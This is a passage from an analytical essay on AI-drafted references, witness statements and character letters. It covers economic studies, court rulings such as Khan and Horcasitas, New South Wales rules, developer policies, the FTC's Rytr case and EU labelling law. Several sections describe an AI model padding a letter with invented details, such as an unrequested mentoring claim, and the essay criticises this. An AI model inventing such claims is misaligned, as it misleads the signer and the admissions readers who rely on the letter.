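Accuracy may even have improved for writers from non-English-speaking countries, though only one of the two measures shows this clearly. ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the novices, perhaps because the experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct it. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that readers screening applicants learn less if AI helps novices about as much as experts, but can learn more than before if it helps experts much more.

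*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI made the letters better, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standardised sections that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned about the AI use placed more value on good letters written by people.

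### From cover letters to references

Over 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never worked for the employer they were applying to, and these workers were all recommending themselves. But Weir is recommending someone else, under her own name, to a department that may hear from her again.

The content of the letters differs even more. Galdin and Silbert assume that a cover letter written in under two minutes contains almost no direct information about ability. Employers learned from the effort the worker had put in, so a tool that removed the effort also removed the information. Weir's letter contains a calibration error and a ranking, and both survive when a model rewrites her sentences. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to do harm where people write to persuade and to help where they write to inform, and a referee writes for both purposes.

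The finding that should carry over most directly is that good wording stops being informative, even in letters people write themselves. Tailoring to the reader should lose its value too. A sentence about how well Tomas would fit into the department's spectroscopy group used to suggest that Weir had looked the department up, but a model can now write it from the department's website. Details about Tomas are more likely to stay informative, because the model can't get them from a website. In Cowgill and colleagues' terms, AI could even make references more informative, since a referee who knows the student can give the model much more than one who doesn't. That depends on whether readers can tell real details from invented ones.

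Weir's reputation may protect her letter less than one would hope. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* suggests that the threat of later punishment could discourage people from faking expertise. But freelancers faced such a threat too, since a bad review could lose them future work, and their letters still stopped predicting good work. A bad review penalizes a freelancer for bad work, not for a misleading letter. Similarly, a department that is disappointed in Tomas may blame him and forget what Weir wrote. She has something to lose only if somebody compares her letters with how her students turn out.

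Readers of references will probably also turn to track records, either the candidate's grades, publications and previous jobs, or how the referee's earlier students have done. Freelancer.com calculates a reputation score for every worker, but a department knows the track records only of referees whose students it has already admitted. If it relies more on those referees, Weir's students may benefit at the expense of Ferreira's, even if Ferreira is the more careful referee.

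Newcomers could lose in the same way, though the evidence from the platform is mixed. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hired workers with no previous jobs on the platform 6.7% less often and those with high reputations 2.2% more often. Cui and colleagues only raise the possibility that newcomers suffer. The record of which applications employers considered doesn't clearly show that they do. Before ChatGPT, newcomers sent 12.5% of the applications and made up 8% of those that employers seriously considered, by Galdin and Silbert's estimate. Afterwards they sent 20.7% and made up 15%, so they were slightly less under-represented than before.

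The danger to newcomers may be greater with references, because a reference is one of the few ways a person without a track record can benefit from someone else's reputation. If employers stopped believing forms like the one Abel and colleagues tested, the young South Africans who used it would have no reviews to offer instead. Cui and colleagues give the same warning about first-time job seekers and college applicants. Doctoral applicants at least have grades and test scores.

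The 19% and 14% figures should not carry over to doctoral admissions at all. They depend partly on able freelancers charging more and losing work to cheaper rivals, and Tomas can't compete for a doctoral place on price.

Admissions readers may also adjust more slowly than employers did, because they choose once a year and may wait five years to find out whether Tomas was as good as Weir said. But the employers didn't wait for results either, and a professor who has read letters for twenty years remembers what letters used to look like, as the experienced employers did.

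## Court rulings and institutional rules

Judges normally give reasons when they pass sentence, and the losing side can appeal if the reasons are bad. Court cases therefore include a reader's own account of why a text is worth less when AI may have written it. Freelancer.com's records lack such an account because employers there never had to explain why they stopped relying on well-tailored letters.

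Most of these cases come from sentencing. After a conviction, the offender can give the court letters of apology and character references from family, friends or employers, and victims or their families can describe the harm. People who write character references seldom answer questions in person, so a judge reads their references much as an admissions reader reads Weir's letter.

### A reference from an offender's brother

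In 2024 Justice David Mossop of the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory sentenced Majad Khan for obtaining property by deception. According to *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, Khan and two others arranged to buy e-cigarettes for $63,600 and handed over envelopes of paper made to look like money. One of Khan's character references came from his brother, who claimed to have known him "both personally and professionally for an extended period" and praised his aversion to disorder and his efforts to keep the streets and driveways clean.

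Mossop expected a man writing a reference for his brother to mention that they were brothers. He also thought the repetitive, unspecific praise, with so much about cleaning, strongly suggested a language model. The missing relationship is the better clue, because a model given no information about the writer will use a phrase that suits any referee. But a man copying an old template could make the same mistake.

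Khan's lawyer said instead that the brother had used computer translation. Mossop accepted that something might have been lost in translation, but still found the language "consistent with" an AI-generated document. Both could have been right, since people also use language models to translate.

Mossop's objection to AI references would apply even if this one were accurate. He said that when a language model helps to write a reference, it "becomes difficult for the court to work out what, if any, weight" to give the facts and opinions in it. He had no reason to think that Khan was untidy, but he couldn't tell which sentences came from someone who knew Khan. An admissions reader has the same difficulty with a letter that mixes Weir's memories with a model's additions.

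Some summaries make the ruling sound firmer. *The case against ChatGPT* (Brown and Jones, 2024), a law firm's commentary, says that courts must give such references so little value as evidence that they cannot influence a trial. The newsletter SemantisAI's *DPP v Khan [2024] ACTSC 19* reports only that the court placed little weight on the reference in this case. In the words LSJ quotes, Mossop sets no fixed discount, which leaves room for a judge to give a reference more weight after learning how the referee produced it.

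Brown and Jones also quote Mossop as suggesting that a lawyer who presents a reference at sentencing should make enquiries and be able to tell the court whether a language model has "written or rewritten" it, or whether automated translation was used. The lawyer can ring the referee and has a duty not to mislead the court. No one has that role between Weir and the admissions committee, so the committee has to ring her itself to find out.

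Mossop called computer translation undesirable because it may not accurately reflect the subtleties of language, a view that could disadvantage referees like Khan's brother. If the brother did write in another language, he would have needed a human translator or better English. Submitting the original with the translation would have helped, because an interpreter could then have checked any phrase that looked odd.

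Khan received a suspended sentence of 21 months and 15 days and a $6,000 fine. Many factors affect a sentence, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the doubtful reference made his harsher, or by how much.

### What a judge's suspicion is worth

Other judges have been blunter. In October 2026, Judge Andrew Cody told a man at Portlaoise District Court in Ireland to "go back to ChatGPT to get a better reference than that", a remark the Irish Examiner used as its headline (2026). He was presumably being sarcastic, but taken literally, he was complaining that the reference was poor, which a judge could also say about plenty of references that people wrote themselves.

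LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* describes the sentencing in New Zealand, in February 2026, of a woman who had pleaded guilty to arson, burglary, assault and resisting police. The fire had done more than $500,000 of damage to the house she rented. Her lawyer told the court that she had written letters of apology to the judge and the victims, but Judge Tom Gilbert was suspicious of them, unlike the judge Srivastava imagines receiving a letter of remorse.

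If a judge doubts a text because it looks AI-written, a referee can defend it more easily than an offender can. The lawyer can ask the referee for an example of what he saw. An offender can repeat her apology, but she has the same motive to say she is sorry as she did the first time. Her actions since the offence, such as repaying some of the damage, would probably be better evidence than either apology.

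Such cases show how experienced readers discount a text. Mossop looked for things that only this writer would have known or mentioned and found none. That was sensible even if he was wrong about the author, because a court learns very little from vague praise about cleanliness, whether a brother or a chatbot wrote it. A wrong guess about authorship does more damage if the judge then distrusts specific facts that the referee really remembered.

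Nobody can tell from the cases how often judges guess correctly that AI wrote a text. A judge comments on a text only if it looks wrong, and usually nobody establishes afterwards who wrote it. Suppose judges criticised 20 references in a year and AI had written 15 of them. Those 15 might be most of the AI-written references that reached the courts, or 15 out of 2,000. In either case, five referees would have been wrongly suspected, and the offenders who relied on them would have suffered for it.

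Physicians did little better than chance at spotting promotion letters written by ChatGPT. Judges may do better when a letter contains a mistake like the missing brother, but they may also do worse because people who write character references vary widely in education and English, and their wording is often stiff or generic.

### A video that spoke for a dead man

The most important ruling so far is in the case of Gabriel Horcasitas, who shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. A jury later convicted him of manslaughter. According to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News, nine relatives and friends spoke at the sentencing hearing in May 2025. The family then played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court, using a text that AI did not write.

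The fullest account of the appeal judges' opinion is Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), an article on a blog about AI incidents. The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice, and later called the video "a true representation" of who he had been. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life they could probably have been friends. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, told Gault for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) that she had written the words herself.

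The sentencing judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, the maximum available because the prosecution had not alleged aggravating factors.

Horcasitas appealed. He had not objected at the hearing, so he had to meet the stricter test of fundamental error. His lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that he had no real chance to rebut the video and that there was no evidence it reflected Pelkey's views. She also argued that the video seemed authentic in a way that a relative reading the same words aloud would not. The state replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said. The two had been close, and the video was consistent with something Pelkey had written that his brother read to the court.

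The state and the victims argued that the video clearly credited Wales as the author, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), while Reller maintained that it did not reveal who had written the words.

On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and left the conviction in place. They objected that the video presented Wales's ideas about her brother as his own statements, which removed "the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he actually said. The figure in the video said it was made with AI, but the judges held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". A judge who hears from Wales what she thinks her brother would have wanted can allow for her grief and ask how she knows, but may forget to make that allowance when watching Pelkey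 appear to say it himself.

The judges compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona murder case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial for a sentencing hearing, but they recorded something that had happened. For the same reason, the judges had no objection to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the family's video, as the technology lawyer Brown (2026) also notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*.

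The state made an evidential argument, that Wales knew her brother and was probably right about him. She may well have been, but a correct prediction of what someone would say is still not that person's word. A model that had read Weir's last fifty letters might predict exactly what she would write about Tomas, but the committee would have her testimony only once she had read the prediction and agreed with it. Pelkey could not do that, so no wording of the disclaimer would have been good enough.

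The judges' reasoning about the effect of the video is less convincing. The figure spoke of forgiveness and asked for no particular sentence, and Lang remarked that he hadn't heard it ask for the maximum. Its words, if anything, favoured leniency, yet he gave a year and a half more than the prosecution wanted. The appeal judges conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had "no question it played a role". Perhaps seeing Pelkey as warm and forgiving made his death seem a greater wrong. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, although she also thinks people have made too much of a single remark in a speech of about half an hour.

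Lang will also impose the new sentence. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read Lang the same script herself. She would not need to change any of the wording, because Lang would know that he was hearing a sister's belief about her brother.

*State v. Horcasitas* is therefore not a ruling against AI drafting. The judges would have had no such objection if Wales had asked a chatbot to help with a speech of her own and then read it to the court, because she would have been speaking for herself. By analogy, their objection does apply to a letter that Weir signs without reading, because it attributes opinions to her that she never formed. Disclosing the AI assistance at the foot of the letter would not make those opinions hers. The analogy is limited because the judges were deciding what is fair to a man facing prison, and an unfair letter of recommendation has milder consequences.

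### Why courts want a witness's own words

Courts have long cared about how witnesses word their evidence. In England and Wales, civil procedure rules require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Lawyers draft most statements anyway, so in practice the rule means they should stay close to what the witness said.

One reason is cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness about her statement. A witness who thinks the car was blue might sign a statement that it was definitely blue, then admit under questioning that she isn't sure. If the statement was in her own words, the court has learned something useful, that she has lost confidence. If a model made the wording firmer, the court may have learned only that. An honest witness then looks as if she has changed her story, and a dishonest one who has changed hers can blame the software.

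Courts also worry that drafting a statement can change what the witness remembers. Psychologists have shown many times that what people read or hear after an event can alter their memory of it. For this reason, England's Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, have had special rules for trial witness statements since 2021. The courts warn lawyers in these rules that memory is malleable, and discourage them from taking a witness through too many drafts.

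This makes adoption less dependable for a witness than for a referee. Checking a draft against memory works only if reading the draft has not changed the memory. A model might add that the car braked late, because cars in accident reports often do. The witness may picture the scene, find that the sentence fits, and approve it in good faith. Weir runs some of this risk too, but she worked with Tomas for six months and probably has a laboratory notebook to consult, whereas the witness may have seen the car for three seconds.

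The third reason is the statement of truth at the end of an English witness statement. The witness declares that she believes the facts stated are true and understands she may face proceedings for contempt of court for making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth. This is an attestation in the strict sense, and the threat of proceedings should make her read carefully. But the declaration covers her belief in the facts and does little about emphasis. She can honestly declare that she believes the car was blue, even if she would have said so with less certainty in her own words.

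Lawyers' drafting raises all these problems too, and courts have tolerated it for generations. But a lawyer, unlike a model, has met the witness and may be disciplined for attributing to her things she did not say. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has consulted on using AI to prepare court documents, including witness statements.

### The New South Wales ban

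The Supreme Court of New South Wales has gone furthest in making this concern a rule. Its practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts it in full and reproduces the text as amended on 28 January 2025.

Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, which should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". The ban also covers using it to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's written evidence. The rules for other documents are more lenient.

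| Document | May AI write it? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chronologies, indexes, summaries of documents | Yes | Restricted material may go only into secure systems |
| Written legal submissions | Yes | The author must verify every citation, and not only by using AI |
| Expert reports | Only with the court's permission | The expert discloses which parts used AI and normally keeps a record of the prompts |
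| Affidavits, witness statements, character references | No | The document must state that AI did not generate its content |

The rules get stricter as a document depends more on what one person knows. Anyone can look up a citation, so the court cares only that somebody has done so. An expert's reasoning is harder to check, but another expert can examine it if there is a record of what the software did. The rules are strictest for witness statements, because nobody else can look up what a witness remembers.

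Suppose Tomas, on a trip to Sydney, is convicted of damaging a car and asks Weir for a character reference. Under this rule, she could not use her usual method of giving notes to a model and editing the result, even if she checked every word and adopted the text as her own. The practice note does exempt tools that merely correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech, translate or help with formatting. So Weir could dictate her reference and have software correct the commas, but not improve the wording. She could also submit the bullet points themselves.

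Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports the ban on rephrasing, because the writers in it seldom corrected the AI versions of their paragraphs. If a court allowed rephrasing as long as the witness approved the result, it would depend on corrections that many people don't make.

Requiring people to state that they did not use AI also changes their incentives. Weir could avoid mentioning AI in her letter to the chemistry department without lying, but a referee in New South Wales who used it has to lie in writing, leave out a statement the court expects, or start again without AI. The requirement doesn't catch everyone. A referee who signs a letter without reading it will sign the statement without reading it too, and a model asked for a character reference that complies with the practice note may include a statement that no AI was used.

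Lawyers Weekly's *'Not a substitute'* reports that a lawyer who uses AI in such documents could be held in contempt of court and have the material thrown out. Chief Justice Andrew Bell told the profession that the rule was meant to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of legal practice. He refused to make an exception for private systems that firms had built themselves. That fits this aim, because a private system may protect a client's confidentiality but has no more information about what the witness saw than a public one.

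The exemptions for transcription and translation help some people a ban could hurt. Khan's brother could have used a translation program under this rule, though a judge might still have discounted the result, as Mossop did. The rule is harder to apply to someone who uses a speech device that predicts whole phrases, because it may be unclear whether the device transcribes or rephrases. The court can permit the use of AI in exceptional cases, but under the practice note it can do so only for attachments to a statement, not for the statement itself.

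Other NSW courts have adopted the same rules on witness statements and references. The Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) repeats them, and the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* applied them to all Local Court proceedings from 12 January 2026. In the Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative AI* (2025), the Chief Justice announced a review of SC Gen 23. Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025) gives 18 December 2025 as the deadline for lawyers' submissions. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed SC Gen 23 in May 2026.

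Elsewhere in Australia, the Federal Court and the Supreme Court of Victoria have issued their own practice notes, so a referee's duties may depend on which court the letter is for. The Victorian note draws on a February 2026 Law Reform Commission report, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*.

### Universities, hospitals and funders

Universities have written many rules about AI in applications, but almost none for referees. In the GradPilot article *The Letter of Recommendation AI Blind Spot Colleges Ignore*, Thacker (2026) examined the AI policies of 174 American universities. Of these universities, 142 have rules about the personal statement, 88 about supplementary essays and 31 about short answers. None of the policies covers letters of recommendation.

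GradPilot, which sells AI checks to applicants, found that zero of 174 universities had an AI rule for referees. That is slightly less striking than it sounds, because 32 of the universities have no rule on AI in personal statements either. One of the 174, the University of Minnesota–Twin Cities, asks undergraduate applicants for neither essays nor letters, so it has nothing to regulate. It is fairer to count only the 142 that restrict AI in personal statements, none of which gives referees guidance on using it. These figures mainly cover undergraduate admissions and may not hold for doctoral programmes like the one Tomas is applying to.

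The closest Thacker found to a position was at Duke, where the admissions office told schools it did not object to teachers and counsellors using AI for letters. Duke has not put this in its public policy. The Common App, the shared application system that many American colleges use, considers it fraud for applicants to pass off AI output as their own work. Its guidance for recommenders on what makes a strong letter does not mention AI.

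Thacker's explanation is mostly practical. The applicant signs a declaration and the teacher signs nothing comparable, so a university has no agreement with the teacher to enforce. Checking letters would also take a great deal of work, and a false alarm would hurt the student. These reasons have some merit, though the courts of New South Wales have the same problem with character references and require a statement in each one. But a court can punish someone who lies to it, while a university that catches a dishonest referee can do little except disregard the letter, which hurts the applicant.

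A better reason to treat personal statements and reference letters differently is that a college reads a personal statement partly to find out how the applicant thinks and writes, so AI wording spoils the evidence. It doesn't read Weir's letter to find out how Weir writes. A sensible rule would therefore give referees more freedom than applicants to use AI wording, but be at least as strict about where the facts and opinions come from. Most universities allow referees that freedom by default, without the strict requirement on facts and opinions.

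Research funders have likewise started with rules for the people they deal with directly, namely reviewers and applicants. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques, mainly to keep applications confidential. In 2025 it announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. Neither rule is addressed to referees who write in support of a young scientist's application.

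Where an institution has no rule, individual readers make their own. In medical residency admissions, Braman intends to penalise AI-written letters, while other doctors openly draft theirs with AI. If both kinds of doctor sit on one committee, a student's chances may depend on which of them reads the file. Thacker advises applicants not to ask their recommenders to disclose AI use, arguing that schools haven't asked and that volunteering it creates more risk than it resolves. Given the experiments on disclosure, that is probably good advice for an individual applicant, but it leaves readers guessing which letters were written with AI until institutions ask every referee whether they used it.

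Thacker raises the option of permitting AI in a letter so long as the content accurately reflects what the recommender knows about the applicant. Weir could then have AI polish her notes or turn them into paragraphs, but she could not include the invented mentoring. The rule should cover judgments as well as knowledge, or a recommender could let the model pick the ranking. Weir could tick a box on the recommendation form to confirm that she has read the letter, that every fact is one she knows or has attributed to its source, and that the opinions are hers. The form could also include space for her to describe in a sentence or two, without assistance, one thing she saw the applicant do.

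## What AI assistants should do when asked to write one

Few institutions tell referees how to use AI, so a letter often depends on what the assistant does by default. If Weir types "Strong letter for Tomas, chemistry PhD" and attaches his CV, the assistant can write two pages immediately or first ask her what she saw Tomas do. The companies that train assistants largely decide which of these it does.

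### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims by Claude that something is true. The rules don't cover performative assertions, which both Claude and the user know aren't a direct expression of Claude's own views. A persuasive essay that a user asks for is one example, and a letter of recommendation seems to be another. When Claude drafts "I supervised Tomas for six months" for Weir, she knows that "I" refers to her.

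Claude can therefore draft the letter without lying. Whether it should help with a letter that will deceive someone is a separate question, which Anthropic leaves to Claude's principles on avoiding harm. These take account of third parties, who here include the admissions reader and the applicants competing with Tomas. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

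Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. The higher standard applies to the mentoring claim, because Weir asked for a strong letter and never mentioned mentoring. Weir may also be the first person the claim misleads. If she assumes that everything in the draft comes from the CV, she will believe something false about Tomas, and the honesty rules forbid Claude to try to create false impressions in a user's mind. A model that pads a letter in the usual way may not be trying to mislead her, but it could avoid the problem by marking what it made up.

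OpenAI (2025) addressed third parties more directly in the October version of its Model Spec. By default, the assistant should not mislead the user, the developer or third parties, and only an explicit instruction can override this. Asking for a "strong letter" is at most an implied request to invent things, so the default applies. OpenAI added that anyone who uses a model's output to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies.

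In an example from the same version, a user wants help writing a Valentine's card to their husband, and the assistant should ask about memories or qualities to include. OpenAI classed a generic card as a violation because it would be unhelpful, not because it would be dishonest, but a generic reference would be both.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a text organised around five values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care covers following relevant social and professional norms and doing work people can rely on. In a newsletter commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice. Professional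 norms require referees to know what they are signing, so care could reasonably include asking Weir for her observations.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, sets limits for customers. It does not name recommendation letters or sworn statements, but it prohibits fake reviews, falsified employment records and misrepresented credentials, and it forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Weir would break that last rule if the department had banned AI letters, but probably not otherwise, since referees have never needed permission to use a secretary.

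An older Anthropic policy prohibited impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated". Read literally, that might have stopped Weir from signing any AI draft. The current policy prohibits impersonating real people to mislead an audience about where content came from, so it would apply to a stranger who had Claude write in Weir's name, but not to Weir. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that a new section on deceptive campaigns was a response to networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. That section is not much help with a professor writing a reference from a CV under deadline.

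The policy is stricter about legal documents. Anthropic treats preparing them for an individual to sign as a high-risk use. A qualified person must review the text first, and the individual must be told that AI helped produce it. A law firm that drafts a witness statement with Claude would have to tell the witness, but the policy does not require it to tell the court, which will rely on the statement.

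### The case against Rytr

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already acted against a similar product, a tool for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of breaking that law by giving customers the means to deceive the public and by unfairly offering a service that could produce numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help produce fake ones. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

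Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes this as the FTC's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

Innovation was only one reason for the reversal. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC also found that its own complaint had not described a violation. The complaint never alleged that anyone had created and used a false review with the tool, and it acknowledged that the tool could be used honestly to give customers a first draft they could edit. It also failed to show that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The FTC repeated Ferguson's argument that the case against Rytr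 would equally condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers", or any other tool that somebody might use for a false advertisement.

Ferguson was right that the ban went too far. A customer who has used a product may want help describing it, just as Weir may want help describing Tomas. But the comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil adds nothing to what its user has to say. A tool that turns a few words into a detailed review adds details the user didn't supply, and readers rely on those details. The FTC could have allowed honest use and made dishonest use harder by requiring Rytr to build its drafts from what customers reported, but neither the ban nor its reversal included that requirement.

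The FTC still accepts that a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. This test is a sensible guide to how an assistant should behave, though it may never apply to an academic reference and it is unclear whether a company "knows" what a user types to its model. An assistant given a page of notes has no reason to suspect Weir, but if a user types "I never taught her, say I did", the assistant should not write the claim.

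### Whether European law requires a label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some labelling since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, companies that provide AI systems must add machine-readable marks to what the systems generate. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

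Weir's letter almost certainly needs no visible label, because she is writing privately to one committee about one applicant, not informing the public. A witness who gives a statement to a court isn't publishing it to inform the public either, even though the Commission interprets "public interest" broadly and the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists justice among the subjects the term covers. The rule might apply to a professor who used AI to write an open letter defending a dismissed colleague.

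The assistant's text could still carry a machine-readable mark, because marking is the provider's duty. The mark would be little use to the admissions reader. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission's guidelines tie the mark to the content's artificial origin and not to who created it, so it wouldn't show whether the calibration error came from Weir or from the model.

Even publishers of public-interest text can omit the label if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. William Fry, another law firm, explains that under the guidelines the reviewer must examine the substance and check facts, and the public must be able to identify whoever is responsible. The exception no longer applies if AI makes any substantive change after sign-off. These conditions are close to adoption, and the last one would be a good rule for referees too. Under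 it, if Weir approved a draft and then asked the assistant to make it warmer, she would have to read it again.

### Eight ways to respond

The law therefore leaves the assistant several possible responses to Weir's request. It can also combine some of them.

| Response | Reader's evidence | Signer's adoption | User's freedom | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft silently | Poor if the notes are thin | Easy to skip | Full | Rewards signers who supply least |
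| Refuse | Some candidates get no letter | Nothing to adopt | None; worst for signers who need help | Sends users to other tools |
| Ask for the signer's facts and judgment first | Best, because they come from someone who knows | Starts before the draft | A short delay | Favours signers who know the candidate |
| Leave marked gaps | Less detail, but none of it invented | Each gap needs a decision | Full | Exposes signers who don't read |
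| Tell the signer to check each claim | Better only if she does it | Strong if the reminder is specific | Full | People learn to ignore stock warnings |
| Raise the recipient's rules | Protects readers who have made rules | Little effect | Full, and better informed | Gives institutions a reason to write rules |
| Suggest disclosure | Useful if it covers who supplied what | May prompt a last check | Full | Can cost honest signers |
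| Add a disclosure unasked | Worse if the disclosure is untrue | Commits her to words she didn't choose | Reduced | Users delete it or leave |

The assistant does the most good by asking Weir questions before it drafts the letter, because she then gives her opinion before she has read a draft. It needs to find out what she saw Tomas do, how he compares with her other students and whether she has any reservations.

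In the earlier invented example, when every signer used AI and the tool wrote detailed letters for nearly anyone, a detailed letter left the reader only 34% confident that the applicant was strong. Suppose instead that every assistant asks the referee for an incident and writes no details without one, and that referees can supply an incident for 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones. The likelihood ratio rises to 2.7 and the reader's confidence to 53%. That is below the 63% before AI, but 80% of strong applicants now have a detailed letter, up from 60%.

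An assistant that can search files may not need to ask about everything. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wanted the assistant to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, and to ask the user only if it was still uncertain. This works well for most tasks but can go wrong in a reference, because Weir did not necessarily witness what is in Tomas's CV. Her own emails and laboratory records are better sources, since they may remind her of things she did witness. The assistant should show her where it found each fact. If it also has her old letters, it can point out that she has already placed four other students in her top three.

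Marked gaps are useful when the signer has nothing to add or won't answer. A placeholder like "[One thing you saw him do]" is hard to overlook, while an invented sentence about mentoring reads like the rest of the letter. If Weir signs without reading, the committee will receive a letter with a bracket in it, which would embarrass her and might hurt Tomas but wouldn't deceive anyone.

A general reminder to check the draft probably does little. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seldom edited the AI versions of their paragraphs, and freelancers sent most of the platform's AI cover letters within a minute. The assistant should point to the one or two phrases that go beyond the notes, so that Weir can check them in a few seconds.

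A disclosure that the assistant adds unasked has the same fault as the mentoring claim, though it looks honest. If the assistant ends the letter with "I have checked every statement", it attributes to Weir something she hasn't yet done and may never do. It can offer her the line separately, to add once she has checked the letter.

Refusing the whole request makes sense only in a few cases, such as when a court forbids this kind of help. If a user wants to include one claim that the assistant knows is false, the assistant can write the rest and say what it left out. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining part of a task, and not to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best.

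### A professor with notes

Suppose Weir pastes in her notes on the calibration error, the three weeks of measurements and the ranking, and adds that Tomas may need some support with theory at first. The assistant already has what it needs, so questions would only waste her time. It should draft the letter and add something like this:

> This draft uses only your notes, and I've kept your ranking and your doubt about theory as you worded them. Could you check "worked independently" in the second paragraph? I inferred it from the calibration story. If the department asks how you wrote the letter, I can suggest a line to add.

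The assistant mentions the doubt about theory in its reply because models tend to drop or soften hedges, and Weir might not notice if this one were gone. It doesn't tell her to disclose anything. Her notes are full and the judgments are hers, so the assistant's help with the wording hardly affects how far the reader can rely on the letter.

### A professor with only a name and a grade

Lena took Weir's lecture course with 200 other students and earned an A minus. Weir can't put a face to the name and asks for a strong letter by tomorrow. The assistant should write the little it can and ask for more in the same reply:

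> Here is a short letter confirming that Lena took your course and earned an A minus. I've marked a space for anything you saw her do. Do you remember any of her work, and can you look up how she ranked in the class? If not, I'd tell Lena today how little you can say, so that she can ask someone who knows her better.

Weir may have more to say than she thinks, even without remembering Lena. Her records might show that Lena came 23rd out of 201, or that only a tenth of the class did better than an A minus. She can also describe what the course covers and how hard the examination is. These facts are useful to a committee.

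If Weir tells the assistant to "just fill in the rest", it can expand on the course but not on Lena's character. The letter will still look thin beside one that another tool has padded with invented praise. That is unfair to Lena, but if such praise won her the place, it would be unfair to whoever lost it. Weir can give Lena a chance to find a better referee by telling her before the deadline how little the letter will contain.

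### A witness preparing a sworn statement

A woman who saw a crash types that she thinks the car was blue and that it came out of a side road fast. She asks the assistant to turn this into a statement for court. Here the assistant should not start with a draft:

> Which court is this for, and do you have a lawyer who can tell you its rules on AI? Before I suggest any wording, could you write down everything you remember, including what you aren't sure about? I can then correct the spelling, but I'll leave "I think" where you put it.

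The assistant asks about the court first because some courts, including those of New South Wales, forbid using AI to rephrase a witness's evidence. If a witness breaks that rule, the court may reject her evidence, which is more serious than the annoyance a professor may cause a committee by breaking a department's rule.

The assistant also has to be careful with its questions. Asking whether the car braked late could alter her memory just as a draft could. "What happened next?" is safer because it doesn't suggest an answer. A template with headings such as "Speed of the vehicle" is also risky, since she may feel she ought to put something under each one.

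Refusing altogether would be hard on a witness who has no lawyer or writes poorly. Where the rules allow, the assistant can put her sentences in chronological order and point out contradictions for her to resolve. If the court requires a declaration that she didn't use AI, the assistant should not add it automatically, because its help may have made the declaration false.

### What a disclosure should say

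Official labels tend to indicate little more than that AI was used. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to Article 50, describes the European Commission's proposed "AI-generated" icons. Anthropic requires users in high-risk cases only to make clear that AI helped produce the advice or decision. A bare label is enough to warn viewers that the event in a video never happened, but an admissions reader needs to know which parts of a letter come from somebody who knows the applicant.

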